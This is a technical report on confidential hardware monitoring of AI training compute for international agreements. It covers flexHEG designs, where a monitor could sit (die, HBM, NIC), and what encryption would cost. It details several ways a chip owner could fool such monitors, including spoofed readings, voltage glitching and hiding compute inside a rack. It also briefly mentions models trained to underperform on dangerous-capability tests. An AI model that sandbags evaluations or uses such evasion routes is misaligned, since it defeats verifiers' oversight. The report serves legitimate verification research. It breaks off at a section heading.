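# The technical feasibility of confidential on-chip monitoring of AI training runs

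## What the monitor must prove, to whom, and what must stay secret

On-chip monitoring of AI training is a proposed way of checking what the owner of AI chips does with them. A small secure processor, the monitor, would sit on or beside each chip, observe the data going in and out, check whether the work follows an agreed rule and report the result. Confidential monitoring also requires that the report reveal nothing else about the model, its training data or the methods behind it. Some of the necessary parts already ship in commercial chips, while others exist only as designs.

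Interest in on-chip monitoring comes from rules that depend on how much computation a model takes to train. This is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP, until another order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the European, American and British approaches and found no independent technical check in any of them, so regulators rely on the figures developers report.

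Within one country that may be enough, because a regulator can send auditors or question the cloud company that rents out the chips. Rival states don't have these options. Ideally, a trusted inspector would see everything and disclose only the conclusion, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that it is extremely difficult to find a body every major power would trust with that access. They propose using hardware in place of the inspector. Their design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), is the best-specified of its kind. It puts the AI chip and its monitor together inside a tamper-protected enclosure.

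The names for the two sides come from computer security. The prover runs the chips and wants to show that it follows a rule, and the verifier wants assurance that it does. The prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier may be a regulator, a rival government or an international agency.

### How a training run uses its hardware

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, together with instructions for combining them with an input. Training adjusts the weights in a repeated cycle. In the forward pass, the network turns a batch of training examples into predictions. In the backward pass, the program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error in those predictions. These values are called gradients. The weight update then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A large run repeats this cycle thousands or millions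 of times over weeks or months.

Nearly all of this is multiplication of large tables of numbers. Accelerators, such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are chips built for that arithmetic. Each has a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which holds weights, gradients and intermediate results but is far too small for a whole frontier model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, which has 405 billion weights, or 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and which Meta trained on 16,000 NVIDIA H100s. Engineers split such a model into shards and put one on each accelerator, so a monitor beside one chip can observe only a fragment of the run.

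The accelerators must constantly exchange intermediate results and gradients to keep their shards in sync. Two networks carry this traffic. The scale-up network joins the accelerators in one rack over very fast links, and the slower scale-out network joins the racks. In NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, as Petrie and Aarne described it in April 2025, nine switches connect 72 accelerators, and network interface controllers (NICs) on the boards connect to the scale-out network. Each board also has a host processor, an ordinary CPU that supplies training data and controls which programs the accelerators run. A separate front-end network connects to storage and the internet.

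### One run as an example

Take a developer that has promised to keep its next training run below 10^26 FLOP, the old American reporting line. It has 100,000 accelerators, which would fill about 1,400 racks of the NVL72 type. Each can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, the rate that Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, uses for an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose that 40 percent of the capacity does useful work. Then:

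100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The 40 percent figure is an assumption, and whether the developer keeps its promise depends on it. If the developer stops after 28 days, the total is 9.7 × 10^25 at 40 percent, which is within the limit of 10^26, but 42 percent would break it. At full use, the maximum a sceptic has to allow for, the cluster would cross the limit in under 12 days and reach 2.4 × 10^26 by day 28. A verifier who knows only the number of chips and the dates can therefore establish that the total is below 2.4 × 10^26, but not whether it is below 10^26. Checking that requires examining the work itself.

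### Hashes, signatures, attestation and trusted execution

A hash is a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, that a public formula computes from any amount of data. Changing one bit of the data produces a completely different hash. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the data, or find two sets of data with the same hash. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment. The prover hands over the hash of a weight shard today and keeps the shard. If an inspector asks for the shard next month, only the original will match the hash. However, an outsider who suspects a particular file can hash it and compare, so careful schemes mix a secret random number into the data before hashing it.

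A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. The signer has a private key, which should never leave the device, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to produce a signature for a message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits that exact message. A monitor's certificate is a signed message stating whether a run met the rule. Much of the engineering goes into guarding the private key because anyone who extracts it can sign whatever they like.

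Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its identity and the software loaded on it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes how it works. The device generates a key pair, ideally in a dedicated security module, and the verifier receives the public key in advance. Later the device takes measurements, such as a hash of its firmware (the low-level code that runs it), and signs them. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the firmware both sides approved. A match shows which program is running on which chip, but not whether the program does what the parties want, so they have to check that beforehand by reading its source code.

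A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Intel, AMD and Arm support TEEs in CPUs, and NVIDIA offers a related feature for accelerators, called confidential computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain how two parties who distrust each other could use a TEE. Each party encrypts its data so that only an agreed program on a particular chip can decrypt it, and the program releases only its result. The weakness is that the chip's users may be the attackers, and they have the chip on their premises. Much of chip security was developed to protect users' secrets, as O'Gara and colleagues note. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes the same mismatch between what TEEs guard against and what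 real adversaries do, and finds that current commercial GPUs lack any trustworthy mechanism for monitoring their use.

### What each side fears

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's problem into four kinds of violation. The example developer could make a false declaration, reporting 40 percent use when the true figure is 50. It could honestly declare work that includes a forbidden dataset and hope that nobody notices. It could run a second, undeclared job on the declared chips. Or it could keep 20,000 more chips in a secret building.

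A monitor can help with everything on that list except the hidden building. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of AI agreements into keeping known chips compliant, steering newly made chips into monitored facilities, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computation. On-chip monitoring addresses only the first task, because a certificate covering the monitored chips can't show whether others exist.

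The prover, by contrast, worries that checking will let others copy its secrets. Baker and colleagues rank weights and algorithms as the most sensitive information a developer could declare, because whoever holds them gains the economic benefit directly, and perhaps one day a strategic one. They consider the locations of data centres less sensitive; even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Training data, the model's architecture and the training settings should also stay secret.

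Training compute depends on the model's architecture and the amount of data, so a rival who learned the exact total and already knew one of the two could estimate the other. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose that the monitors summarize their records before anything leaves the cluster. Each device issues detailed "receipts" for its share of the work. The monitors add these up, then replace the sum with a claim that the model took less compute than some limit. In the example, the verifier would learn that the total was below 10^26, but not that it was 9.7 × 10^25.

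Both sides also have to worry that whoever designs or builds the monitor could leave a backdoor in it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that mutually suspicious blocs might each supply a processor, with the device locking if their outputs differ.

### The claims, from easy to hard

The simplest useful claim is how many accelerators were linked together. This number sets an upper limit on the size of a run, and Petrie and colleagues suggest that a verifier might exempt small clusters with little outside bandwidth from closer checks. Securing the claim is somewhat harder than stating it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between two supposedly separate clusters.

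Petrie and Aarne call proving total FLOP relatively straightforward once the monitors have an accurate compute graph, a record of which operations the accelerators applied to which blocks of data and how data moved between them. Producing that graph would take much more work than counting FLOP from it. Their April 2025 estimate allots about 24 person-years to the description language, checks and tools needed for the graph, and four to basic checks on the finished graph, such as a FLOP count. A prover could also do some of the computation elsewhere and bring in the result disguised as training data. Petrie and colleagues leave this loophole open, though they think it is solvable.

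A limit on training is of little use unless the monitor can distinguish training from other work, such as answering users' questions with a finished model or simulating the climate. Large-scale training has a recognisable pattern of steady, heavy chip use and regular communication between chips. Ansari reports classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, but only when operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work, and O'Gara and colleagues list obvious ways to do this, such as adding irrelevant computation or splitting the job across several data centres.

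It is harder still to prove what kind of training took place, such as whether it used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, or whether it drew on forbidden data. Petrie and colleagues suggest showing that every data item came from a known, audited dataset, a solution they admit is naive. Petrie and Aarne set aside ten or more person-years just to explore more sophisticated checks on the kind of training.

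The last claim a monitor might have to prove is that the developer ran a required evaluation, such as a test of whether the model can help someone build a weapon. The monitor has to establish that the tested model is the one the training run produced and that the test ran properly. The weights must stay hidden from the tester, and the questions must stay hidden from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to pass. Petrie and colleagues report that researchers have already prototyped such mutually private tests on existing confidential computing hardware. But a developer might also train a model to underperform on dangerous tasks in general, in which case an accurate certificate of its score could still mislead people about what the model can do. Detecting such training remains an open problem.

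No monitor can tell, for example, whether a person searching a computer system for flaws means to repair them or exploit them, because both searches look the same on the chip.

To prove a negative claim, such as "no run above 10^26 FLOP took place on these chips", the prover has to account for everything the chips did, including idle time, so that no unexplained capacity remains for the forbidden run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes the prover's whole task as showing that no undeclared workload ran on the cluster. In the example, over 28 days at 40 percent use, the unused 60 percent of capacity amounts to 1.45 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the declared run. Most of that is waiting time that nobody could use, but the verifier needs a reason to believe so.

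### Three adversaries

How strong the monitor must be depends on who is trying to defeat it. Petrie and Aarne start with a company that cheats covertly. It has the chips in its possession but must limit the scheme to a few trusted employees, because any of them might talk. It would look for a firmware flaw that it could later pass off as an accident, or tamper with a few devices and report them lost. Volkswagen's emissions fraud, one of the larger known deceptions of this type, involved dozens of employees.

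A state that cheats covertly can assign hundreds of specialists to the effort. It may also have helped design or manufacture the monitor, and could have subtly weakened the enclosure against one particular laser attack. But it wants to look compliant, so random inspections and foreign intelligence services limit what it will risk.

A state that breaks out openly no longer cares what inspectors find. It can assign thousands of experts to disable the monitors, and once they know how to disable one, they can go on to disable the rest of the fleet.

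If a treaty requires only verification, the monitor does not have to withstand open breakout, because a state that openly breaks the rule has already revealed the violation. Petrie and Aarne argue that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for this purpose, because it shows afterwards that somebody opened it, so nobody could tamper with many devices undetected. Ansari also concludes that tamper evidence is the right standard, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections. Enforcement is much harder, because the chips themselves must block forbidden work even after the owner openly breaks the rule. The enclosure then has to be tamper-responsive, permanently disabling the accelerator before an attacker reaches the keys or the rule-checking logic.

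Tamper evidence works only if someone checks it in time. The example cluster needs 29 days to reach the limit, so an inspector who checks the seals every three months might find them broken two months after the forbidden model was finished.

Scale makes it harder for the developer to deceive the verifier. To hide a tenth of the example run, the developer would have to falsify the records of some 10,000 accelerators, which would be difficult to do by hand and in secret, though a firmware flaw that works on every device at once would make it much easier. Scale does not protect the developer's secrets in the same way. Petrie and Aarne, who treat outside thieves as a separate case, observe that compromising a single device might be enough to steal valuable weights. Hardware that is secure enough to detect cheating could therefore still be too weak to protect the developer's secrets.

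### From weight snapshots to flexHEG

Shavit's 2023 paper introduced the field's basic set-up, in which a prover will cheat only if it can still appear compliant, a verifier must not see the model, and chips occasionally log a trace of the weights in their memory. An owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation, so the scheme relied on inspectors to examine a random sample of chips for damage.

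The flexHEG proposal began with more ambitious requirements. An August memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), required that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently destroying the device, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. An interim report later that month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), added detail to the design and proposed that the monitor accept new firmware only if a quorum of authorised parties had signed it.

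Both drew on a concept of David "davidad" Dalrymple's, in which chips would enforce an agreed set of rules by themselves and authorities would not know where the chips were. Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, proposed something less ambitious in a three-part series of April 2025, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned. They judged it unlikely that a chip could check every relevant rule unaided, and implausible that anyone could justify so much trust in untried hardware. They concluded that early versions would need occasional physical inspections, and hence a register of who owns the devices and where they are. They also gave a prominent role to monitors that only support claims and enforce nothing, which are simpler and easier to build.

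Petrie and Aarne turned the concept into 25 design goals under six purposes. Five goals concern the ability to make guarantees, including access to the accelerator's data and an accurate clock. Four concern resistance to attack, one concerns authorised updates, and three concern the absence of backdoors. Three concern readiness for large-scale deployment, with 2027 as the target. The largest group, nine goals, limits the burden on the developer. The monitor should add little cost, power use or network delay, fit standard racks and cooling, and rarely raise false alarms. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations demand it, and 20 percent with high-level political backing.

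## Choosing where the monitor sits

A monitor's position determines which data it can read, how easily the chip's owner can falsify that data, and which companies have to help install it. Petrie and Aarne consider five sources of data. The contents of HBM reveal the model's weights and architecture. The instructions sent to an accelerator specify its calculations, and network traffic indicates how the accelerators divided the work. Performance counters, which chips already contain, tally operations and memory accesses. Power use is less informative but hard to falsify without altering the hardware, and an existing flexHEG prototype relies on it. A monitor with several sources can compare them, so the owner would have to falsify them all consistently.

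### Bystanders and interlocks

The simplest monitor is a bystander, which takes measurements but does not carry any of the data that the accelerator needs. It could be a card in a spare PCIe slot, the standard socket for adding devices to a server. NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read an accelerator's HBM over PCIe using direct memory access (DMA), and the trays of an NVL72 rack have eight slots for storage drives, some of which the operator may not need. However, the readings reach the monitor through components that the owner controls. The owner could attach a device to the wires and send the monitor recorded readings from a permitted job while the accelerator runs a forbidden one. The forbidden job would run normally because it does not depend on what the monitor receives.

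An interlock prevents that trick by sitting on the data path, where all data and instructions must pass through it to reach the accelerator. The owner can't feed the interlock false data without also feeding it to the accelerator and ruining the computation. An interlock can also stop the flow, so it can enforce rules as well as check compliance with them.

An interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box because the accelerator can work only on data that came in through the interlock, and the rest of the cluster can't use its results until they leave the same way. Suppose the example developer secretly assigns 20,000 of its 100,000 declared accelerators to a second job. Those accelerators would have to exchange gradients, so the interlocks would log traffic that didn't match any declared job, even without information about what was happening inside the chips. Petrie and Aarne add that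 this approach has a commercial advantage, because the designers of a new accelerator would have to disclose less about its internals and the monitor would need less adaptation to fit it.

An interlock on the outside links cannot measure how much arithmetic a chip did between an input and an output, so an exact FLOP count still requires a counter inside the chip or some way of rechecking the work. The argument for placing the monitor there also fails if the accelerator has any other connection to the outside. The interlock must keep up with the link, so each generation of chips needs a faster interlock. Ansari calls the performance loss from passing all of a chip's traffic through a monitor an open engineering question. Petrie and Aarne suggest a lighter version, in which existing hardware moves and encrypts the data while the monitor reads the buffer it passes through.

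### Six positions compared

The positions below are listed from the centre of the accelerator outwards. Readings taken further out are easier to fake. The one exception is firmware, which runs on the accelerator die but which an attacker may be able to replace.

| Position | What it can read | What it misses | How the owner could fake its readings | Who must cooperate | Can existing machines take it? |
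|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on the accelerator die | Instructions, operation counts, possibly all data on the chip | Work on chips that lack the block | Alter the silicon itself, which is very hard | Accelerator designer | No |
| Firmware on the die's control cores | Counters, instructions, memory | Anything the hardware hides from those cores | Trick the chip into loading altered firmware | Accelerator designer, who signs the firmware | Yes, through an update |
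| Chiplet beside the die | Traffic on the links that run through it | Data that stays on the die | Rewire the inside of the package, which is hard | Accelerator designer and packaging firm | No |
| Layer under the HBM stack | Weights, gradients and other memory traffic | Data that stays on the die; chips without HBM | Separate and rejoin the stack, which is hard | Memory makers and accelerator designer | No |
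| NIC | Scale-out traffic; memory, through DMA | Scale-up traffic inside the rack | Hard for traffic, easier for memory reads | NIC maker and data-centre operator | Yes, through new firmware or a replacement NIC |
| Server management module | Power use and board status; possibly memory, through DMA | Traffic between accelerators | Tamper with the wires that feed it | Server maker and data-centre operator | Yes, by swapping the module |

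### Inside the accelerator's package

Signals that never leave the die are the hardest to falsify. An attacker would probably need a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and rebuilds circuits at microscopic scale. The factory prints the chip and its monitor as one pattern, so nobody could divert chips before the monitor is added. Ansari describes an extreme version from earlier work by Petrie, with 10,000 small security blocks spread over the chip. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors and deducts every authorised computation from an allowance. Together they would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 percent. No single protective boundary surrounds the blocks, but their large number makes them difficult to disable one by one. They would enforce a quota without recording what the chip computed, so they would do little to verify claims about training data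 or methods.

Time is the larger problem with putting anything on the die. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that it would take one to four years to add a monitor to all leading accelerator designs. They then allow 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, for the older chips to lose their value in frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for AI developers, similarly warns that organisations must approach chip vendors while the architecture is still being designed, because they can't influence it afterwards.

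A firmware monitor would be much quicker to deploy, because an update could add it to machines already in use. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control cores each, and some of these power a system processor with access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. An update could turn such a core into a monitor. The H100 also has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses and link traffic. But these counters are meant for debugging and can be accessed through firmware interfaces, and Ansari judges a monitor based on them to be the weakest option against an adversary.

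Only the manufacturer can sign an update for these cores, and outsiders would struggle to audit firmware on a proprietary chip. An attacker with physical access to the chip might also bypass the signature check. In a voltage glitch attack, the attacker disturbs the power supply while the chip checks its firmware during start-up. If the timing is right and the chip lacks defences, it accepts unsigned firmware.

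A chiplet, a small separate die in the same package, would be easier to trust than a monitor built into the accelerator die. Its makers could publish its whole design without exposing the accelerator's, and inspectors could scan randomly chosen samples and compare them with the published version. If the package routes the accelerator's outside links through the chiplet, it becomes an interlock. The accelerator's designer still has to make room for the chiplet, and the limits on space and delay get tighter closer to the die.

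### Guaranteeable Memory

Nearly everything a large training run uses passes through HBM, which makes the memory an attractive place for a monitor. *Guaranteeable Memory* (Petrie, 2025) proposes an open-source "guarantee chiplet" beneath the HBM stacks. The chiplet would observe memory traffic directly and could take snapshots of the memory, record the GPU's instructions, or recheck random samples of the declared computations and data transfers.

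Petrie claims that this position has three advantages. The chiplet has direct access to the memory, so it doesn't rely on accurate reports from any other component, including the accelerator die. HBM follows a common standard, so one design could suit several companies' accelerators. And the chiplet's place in the package makes it hard to reach.

Measuring from the memory side has a precedent. *A Limits Study of Memory-side Tiering Telemetry*, by Petrucci, Zacarias and Roberts, reports on an experimental logger from the memory manufacturer Micron that captures precise access patterns without disturbing the running program. But the logger works with CXL, a standard for attaching extra memory to a server. HBM carries far more traffic than CXL, so a monitor under HBM would have to record only a sample of the accesses.

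The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stack has little room for a monitor. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes how manufacturers pile 8 or 12 memory dies on a logic base die and connect the stack to the accelerator with more than 1,000 wires. The industry standard raised the stack's height limit from 720 to 775 micrometres because manufacturers had already thinned the dies and narrowed the gaps between them to fit more layers. A monitor under the stack would take up height that memory could use. It would also add heat, which memory tolerates poorly, and HBM failures are already the leading cause of GPU failures. If 99 percent of bonds succeed, bonding one more layer would also ruin about one more stack in a hundred.

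Putting the monitor's circuits into the base die would avoid the extra layer. Base dies were standard parts until recently, but Patel and colleagues report that custom ones are arriving with HBM4, the current generation, and that NVIDIA, AMD and OpenAI are all working on custom HBM. Memory makers have also been trying to put processors in or near their stacks to improve performance. A monitor could likewise be built into a custom base die, provided that both the memory maker and the accelerator designer agree.

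Petrie's claim of built-in tamper resistance is plausible, though removing an HBM stack is feasible. Buyers in China already desolder stacks from GPU packages to get around export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. Putting a stack back with a thousand connections rerouted around the monitor would be much harder.

A monitor in the HBM would also miss some activity. Data that stays in the small memories on the accelerator die never reaches HBM, and some AI chips have no HBM at all. A comparison at Future of Memory and Storage (2025), an industry conference, lists Groq's chip as using only memory on the die. NVIDIA now offers racks of Groq chips alongside its own for answering users' queries. Such chips could also matter for training, because in reinforcement learning a model has to generate a large number of answers to learn from. A monitor in the HBM would miss whatever part of that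 work a developer moved to Groq chips.

### The network interface controller

The management module at the edge of the board is the easiest component to replace. It plugs in, follows a common standard and already has access to power readings. But it shares the weakness of other security chips that sit apart from the processor they report on. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) covers attacks that exploit this weakness by inserting a device into the connection between a processor and the separate chip that attests to its software.

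Petrie and Aarne prefer the NIC. Like the management module, it is a separate part that another manufacturer can supply, and Amazon already fits its own NICs to its NVL72 systems. But the NIC also sits on the main path between an accelerator and the other racks. Modern NICs have programmable processors and encryption circuits that handle 800 gigabits per second. A NIC can also read HBM through DMA. It would act as an interlock for network traffic, which has to pass through it, but the accelerator could use its memory without going through the NIC. A verifier should therefore trust the NIC's readings of network traffic and memory to different degrees.

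Petrie and Aarne estimate that analysing existing NICs would take two to four person-years, and that designing an open monitor block for NIC makers to build in would take 10 to 40. The same block could later move to the HBM or the accelerator die. If integration proves straightforward, they expect deployment within two to four years. But large cloud companies have their own network hardware and cluster management, which would be costly to replace.

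Amazon's Nitro system is the main precedent. A cloud server often runs several virtual machines, each acting as a separate computer for a different customer. Amazon moved security-sensitive work, including networking, from the server's main processor to a Nitro card, so that a customer who takes over the main processor can't reach other customers.

NVIDIA has since built something closer to what a treaty monitor would need. Its BlueField-4 is a data processing unit (DPU), essentially a NIC with a substantial computer attached. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's current rack, a feature called Astra connects the DPU directly to the scale-out network's NICs, so the DPU can configure and monitor them without involving the host processor. NVIDIA says this is the first time a DPU has controlled all network traffic into and out of a server. That includes traffic on the front-end network, which a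 monitor must also cover because training data arrives through it. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) adds that every Vera Rubin system comes with a BlueField, which collects measurements at the network's full speed.

Astra, however, mostly controls traffic rather than carrying it. The customer's data travels through the ordinary NICs, which apply the rules that the DPU sets, so a full interlock would need trustworthy circuits in those NICs as well. Both Nitro and Astra also protect a data centre's operator from its customers, whereas a treaty monitor would have to guard against the operator. These products show that a security boundary at the NIC can work at commercial scale and speed, but they provide no evidence that it would hold against the machine's owner.

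Building the DPU into every system could also make it harder for outsiders to replace. Petrie and Aarne liked the NIC partly because a third party could replace it without the accelerator designer's help. That is less likely to remain possible as NVIDIA integrates its networking chips more closely with its GPUs.

### Traffic that never reaches the NIC

The biggest gap in the NIC's coverage is the scale-up network. Each GPU in a Vera Rubin rack can exchange 3 terabytes (TB) per second with the others over NVLink, NVIDIA's scale-up link, and 0.45 TB per second with systems outside the rack. NVLink provides about 87 percent of this combined capacity. It also carries much of the traffic that would identify the computation. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) lists three kinds of work that benefit from NVLink: adding up results across GPUs, splitting a model between them, and routing each piece of text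 to the specialised parts of a model that should process it.

A whole model may now fit inside one rack. The rack's 72 Rubin GPUs have 20.7 TB of HBM in total, about 25 times the size of Llama 3's weights. Gradients and other values used in training take up several times as much space as the weights, but the rack would have enough memory for them too. Each rack could then train a full copy of the model and exchange little except gradients with the other racks.

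In that arrangement, the example developer could cheat without changing its gradient traffic, because the size of a gradient exchange depends on the number of weights, not on how many training examples each rack processed beforehand. The developer could declare 40 percent use but reach 50 percent by giving every rack a quarter more examples per cycle. The racks would still exchange the same amount of gradient data in the same number of cycles, but the total after 28 days would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the limit. A monitor on the front-end network might detect the extra training data coming in, unless the developer reused examples already stored in the rack.

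An entire forbidden run, however, would take too long inside a single rack. At the example's rate of 10^15 FLOP per second each, 72 accelerators would need 44 years at full use to reach 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size has to spread over many racks and communicate between them, where a NIC-based monitor can detect it.

Newer hardware weakens this reassurance. A Vera Rubin rack can perform 1.26 × 10^18 operations per second in an 8-bit format that developers use for training. If the rule counts 8-bit operations like any other FLOP, one rack at full use would reach the limit in two and a half years. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* describes an announced system with 576 GPUs and 5 × 10^18 such operations per second, which could reach it in under eight months. No real run sustains these peak rates, but the amount of work that could escape a NIC-based monitor is growing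 quickly.

One remedy is for the NIC to read samples of HBM through DMA and check them against what the developer declared. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a sophisticated owner might falsify these reads, since they pass through several components. When they wrote, NVIDIA's confidential computing also blocked such reads by other companies' devices. Another remedy is to put monitors in the rack's NVLink switches. This would close the gap with an interlock, but the switches are NVIDIA products and together handle 216 TB per second.

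The third option is to draw the boundary around the whole rack and treat it as one large accelerator, with the NICs and the front-end connection as its only exits. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* notes that the 72 GPUs already behave as a single accelerator. The monitor could then record what entered and left the rack, but it would need another way to measure how much computing happened inside. In the example run, a monitor at the NIC would therefore be well placed to check which racks worked together, but poorly placed to distinguish 40 percent use from 50.

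### What encryption would cost

Data that leaves a protected enclosure needs encryption, or an attacker could read or alter it on the wire. The size of the enclosure determines which links are exposed. If it surrounds only the accelerator die, even traffic to HBM is exposed. If it surrounds one accelerator and its memory, NVLink is the first exposed link. If it surrounds a rack, only the network outside the rack is exposed.

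Petrie and Aarne estimate the burden for AES-GCM, a widely used method that both encrypts data and attaches a short tag that reveals any alteration. With a 256-bit key, the encryption applies 14 rounds of about four operations to each byte, or roughly 50 operations. The tag takes about half as much work again, which brings the total to 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers, so the share of its arithmetic that encryption would use is:

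share = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15)

For HBM, at 3 TB per second, this comes to 11 percent. For NVLink, at 900 gigabytes (GB) per second, it is 3 percent, and for the PCIe connection towards the wider network, at 128 GB per second, 0.5 percent. (The printed formula for PCIe repeats the HBM bandwidth by mistake, but the 0.5 percent is correct for 128 GB.)

The bandwidths have grown a good deal since then. The next table applies the same 75 operations per byte to NVIDIA's current figures for a Rubin GPU, which can perform 1.75 × 10^16 8-bit floating-point operations per second. The last column gives the number of encryption engines needed to keep up if each handles 800 gigabits per second in each direction.

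| Link | H100 bandwidth | Share of H100 arithmetic | Rubin bandwidth | Share of Rubin arithmetic | Engines per Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3 TB/s | 11% | 19.2 TB/s | 8% | 96 |
| NVLink | 0.9 TB/s | 3% | 3 TB/s | 1.3% | 15 |
| Outside network (PCIe on the H100) | 0.128 TB/s | 0.5% | 0.45 TB/s | 0.2% | 2 to 3 |

On this measure, the relative burden of encryption has fallen, because arithmetic capacity has grown almost ninefold while HBM bandwidth has grown about sixfold and the other links about three and a half times. But this measure understates the burden on Rubin, because encryption works on whole numbers and individual bits, which floating-point circuits can't help with. NVIDIA has severely cut whole-number arithmetic in Rubin, to only 2.5 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second according to an earlier specification published by Wccftech. That is an eighth of the H100's rate.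 At that rate, encrypting HBM traffic would take nearly six times the chip's entire whole-number capacity, NVLink traffic 90 percent and outside network traffic 14 percent. Even for the H100, the percentages only roughly indicate the energy and chip area involved.

Encryption is most practical in dedicated circuits, which do not interfere with the accelerator's arithmetic. AES-GCM suits these circuits because the engine can generate a stream of random-looking bits before the data arrives, then combine the two in a single fast step. Encryption therefore adds almost no delay, and the authentication tag can follow separately. Fixed circuits can also be designed to leak less about the key through timing and power use than software does. The engine must never use the same starting number twice with one key, because a single repeat could let an attacker work out the secret authentication key.

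Circuits that can encrypt traffic on the outside network are already on sale. Petrie and Aarne asked for a NIC that could encrypt 800 or ideally 1,600 gigabits per second. The NIC hardware in BlueField-4 encrypts data at 800 gigabits per second as it passes through. ServeTheHome reports that each GPU in a Vera Rubin tray has 1,600 gigabits per second of scale-out capacity, so two of these units would cover one GPU. Encrypting NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of 15 encryption engines per GPU, which only NVIDIA could add.

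HBM is the hardest case. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) proposes an accelerator that encrypts and authenticates its external memory, with negligible slowdown from the integrity checks. Doing this at 19.2 TB per second would still be a large engineering task, but it is unnecessary if the enclosure contains the memory.

For cases where the engines can't keep up, Petrie and Aarne describe a substitute that takes less computation because it authenticates only some of the traffic. The sender attaches a tag to every block of data, but most of the tags are dummies. A secret seed shared with the receiver determines which are real, and the receiver checks a random selection of those. If it checks one block in 1,000, an attacker who alters a single block has a 99.9 percent chance of going undetected. If the attacker alters 10,000 blocks, the chance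 falls to about 1 in 22,000. This would protect well against large-scale falsification, but the data would travel unencrypted, so anyone with access to the cable could copy the weights.

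## Using the confidential computing that chips already have

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs already have several features that a monitor needs: a secret signing key, a way to report which firmware they are running, and circuits that encrypt data entering and leaving the chip. NVIDIA sells these features as confidential computing, mainly to customers who want to process private data or run valuable models on somebody else's machines. If the same features could help verify a treaty, verification could start with chips that developers already own.

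### From the fused key to the encrypted links

In a server with eight of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, each GPU holds a private signing key that NVIDIA fused into it at the factory. No software, firmware or host system can read the key.

A GPU runs commands from the server's main processor, so that processor needs its own TEE. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both create a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the server's operating system never receives. The customer's program runs inside this virtual machine, and so does the GPU driver, the software that sends commands to the GPU (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*).

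When the server starts, each GPU checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware and measures what it has loaded. The main processor measures the software in the virtual machine. Both sign their measurements, and NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service compares them with known good values. If everything matches, a key server releases the key that decrypts the customer's model or data. This check normally happens once, at start-up, so it does not slow down later work.

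In confidential computing mode, the chips encrypt what they send one another. AES-GCM protects data crossing PCIe between the CPU and the GPUs, and a separate encrypted channel carries commands. Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the NVLink traffic among themselves. NVIDIA's threat model treats everything inside a GPU's package as safe, including the high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### What NVIDIA supports in late 2026

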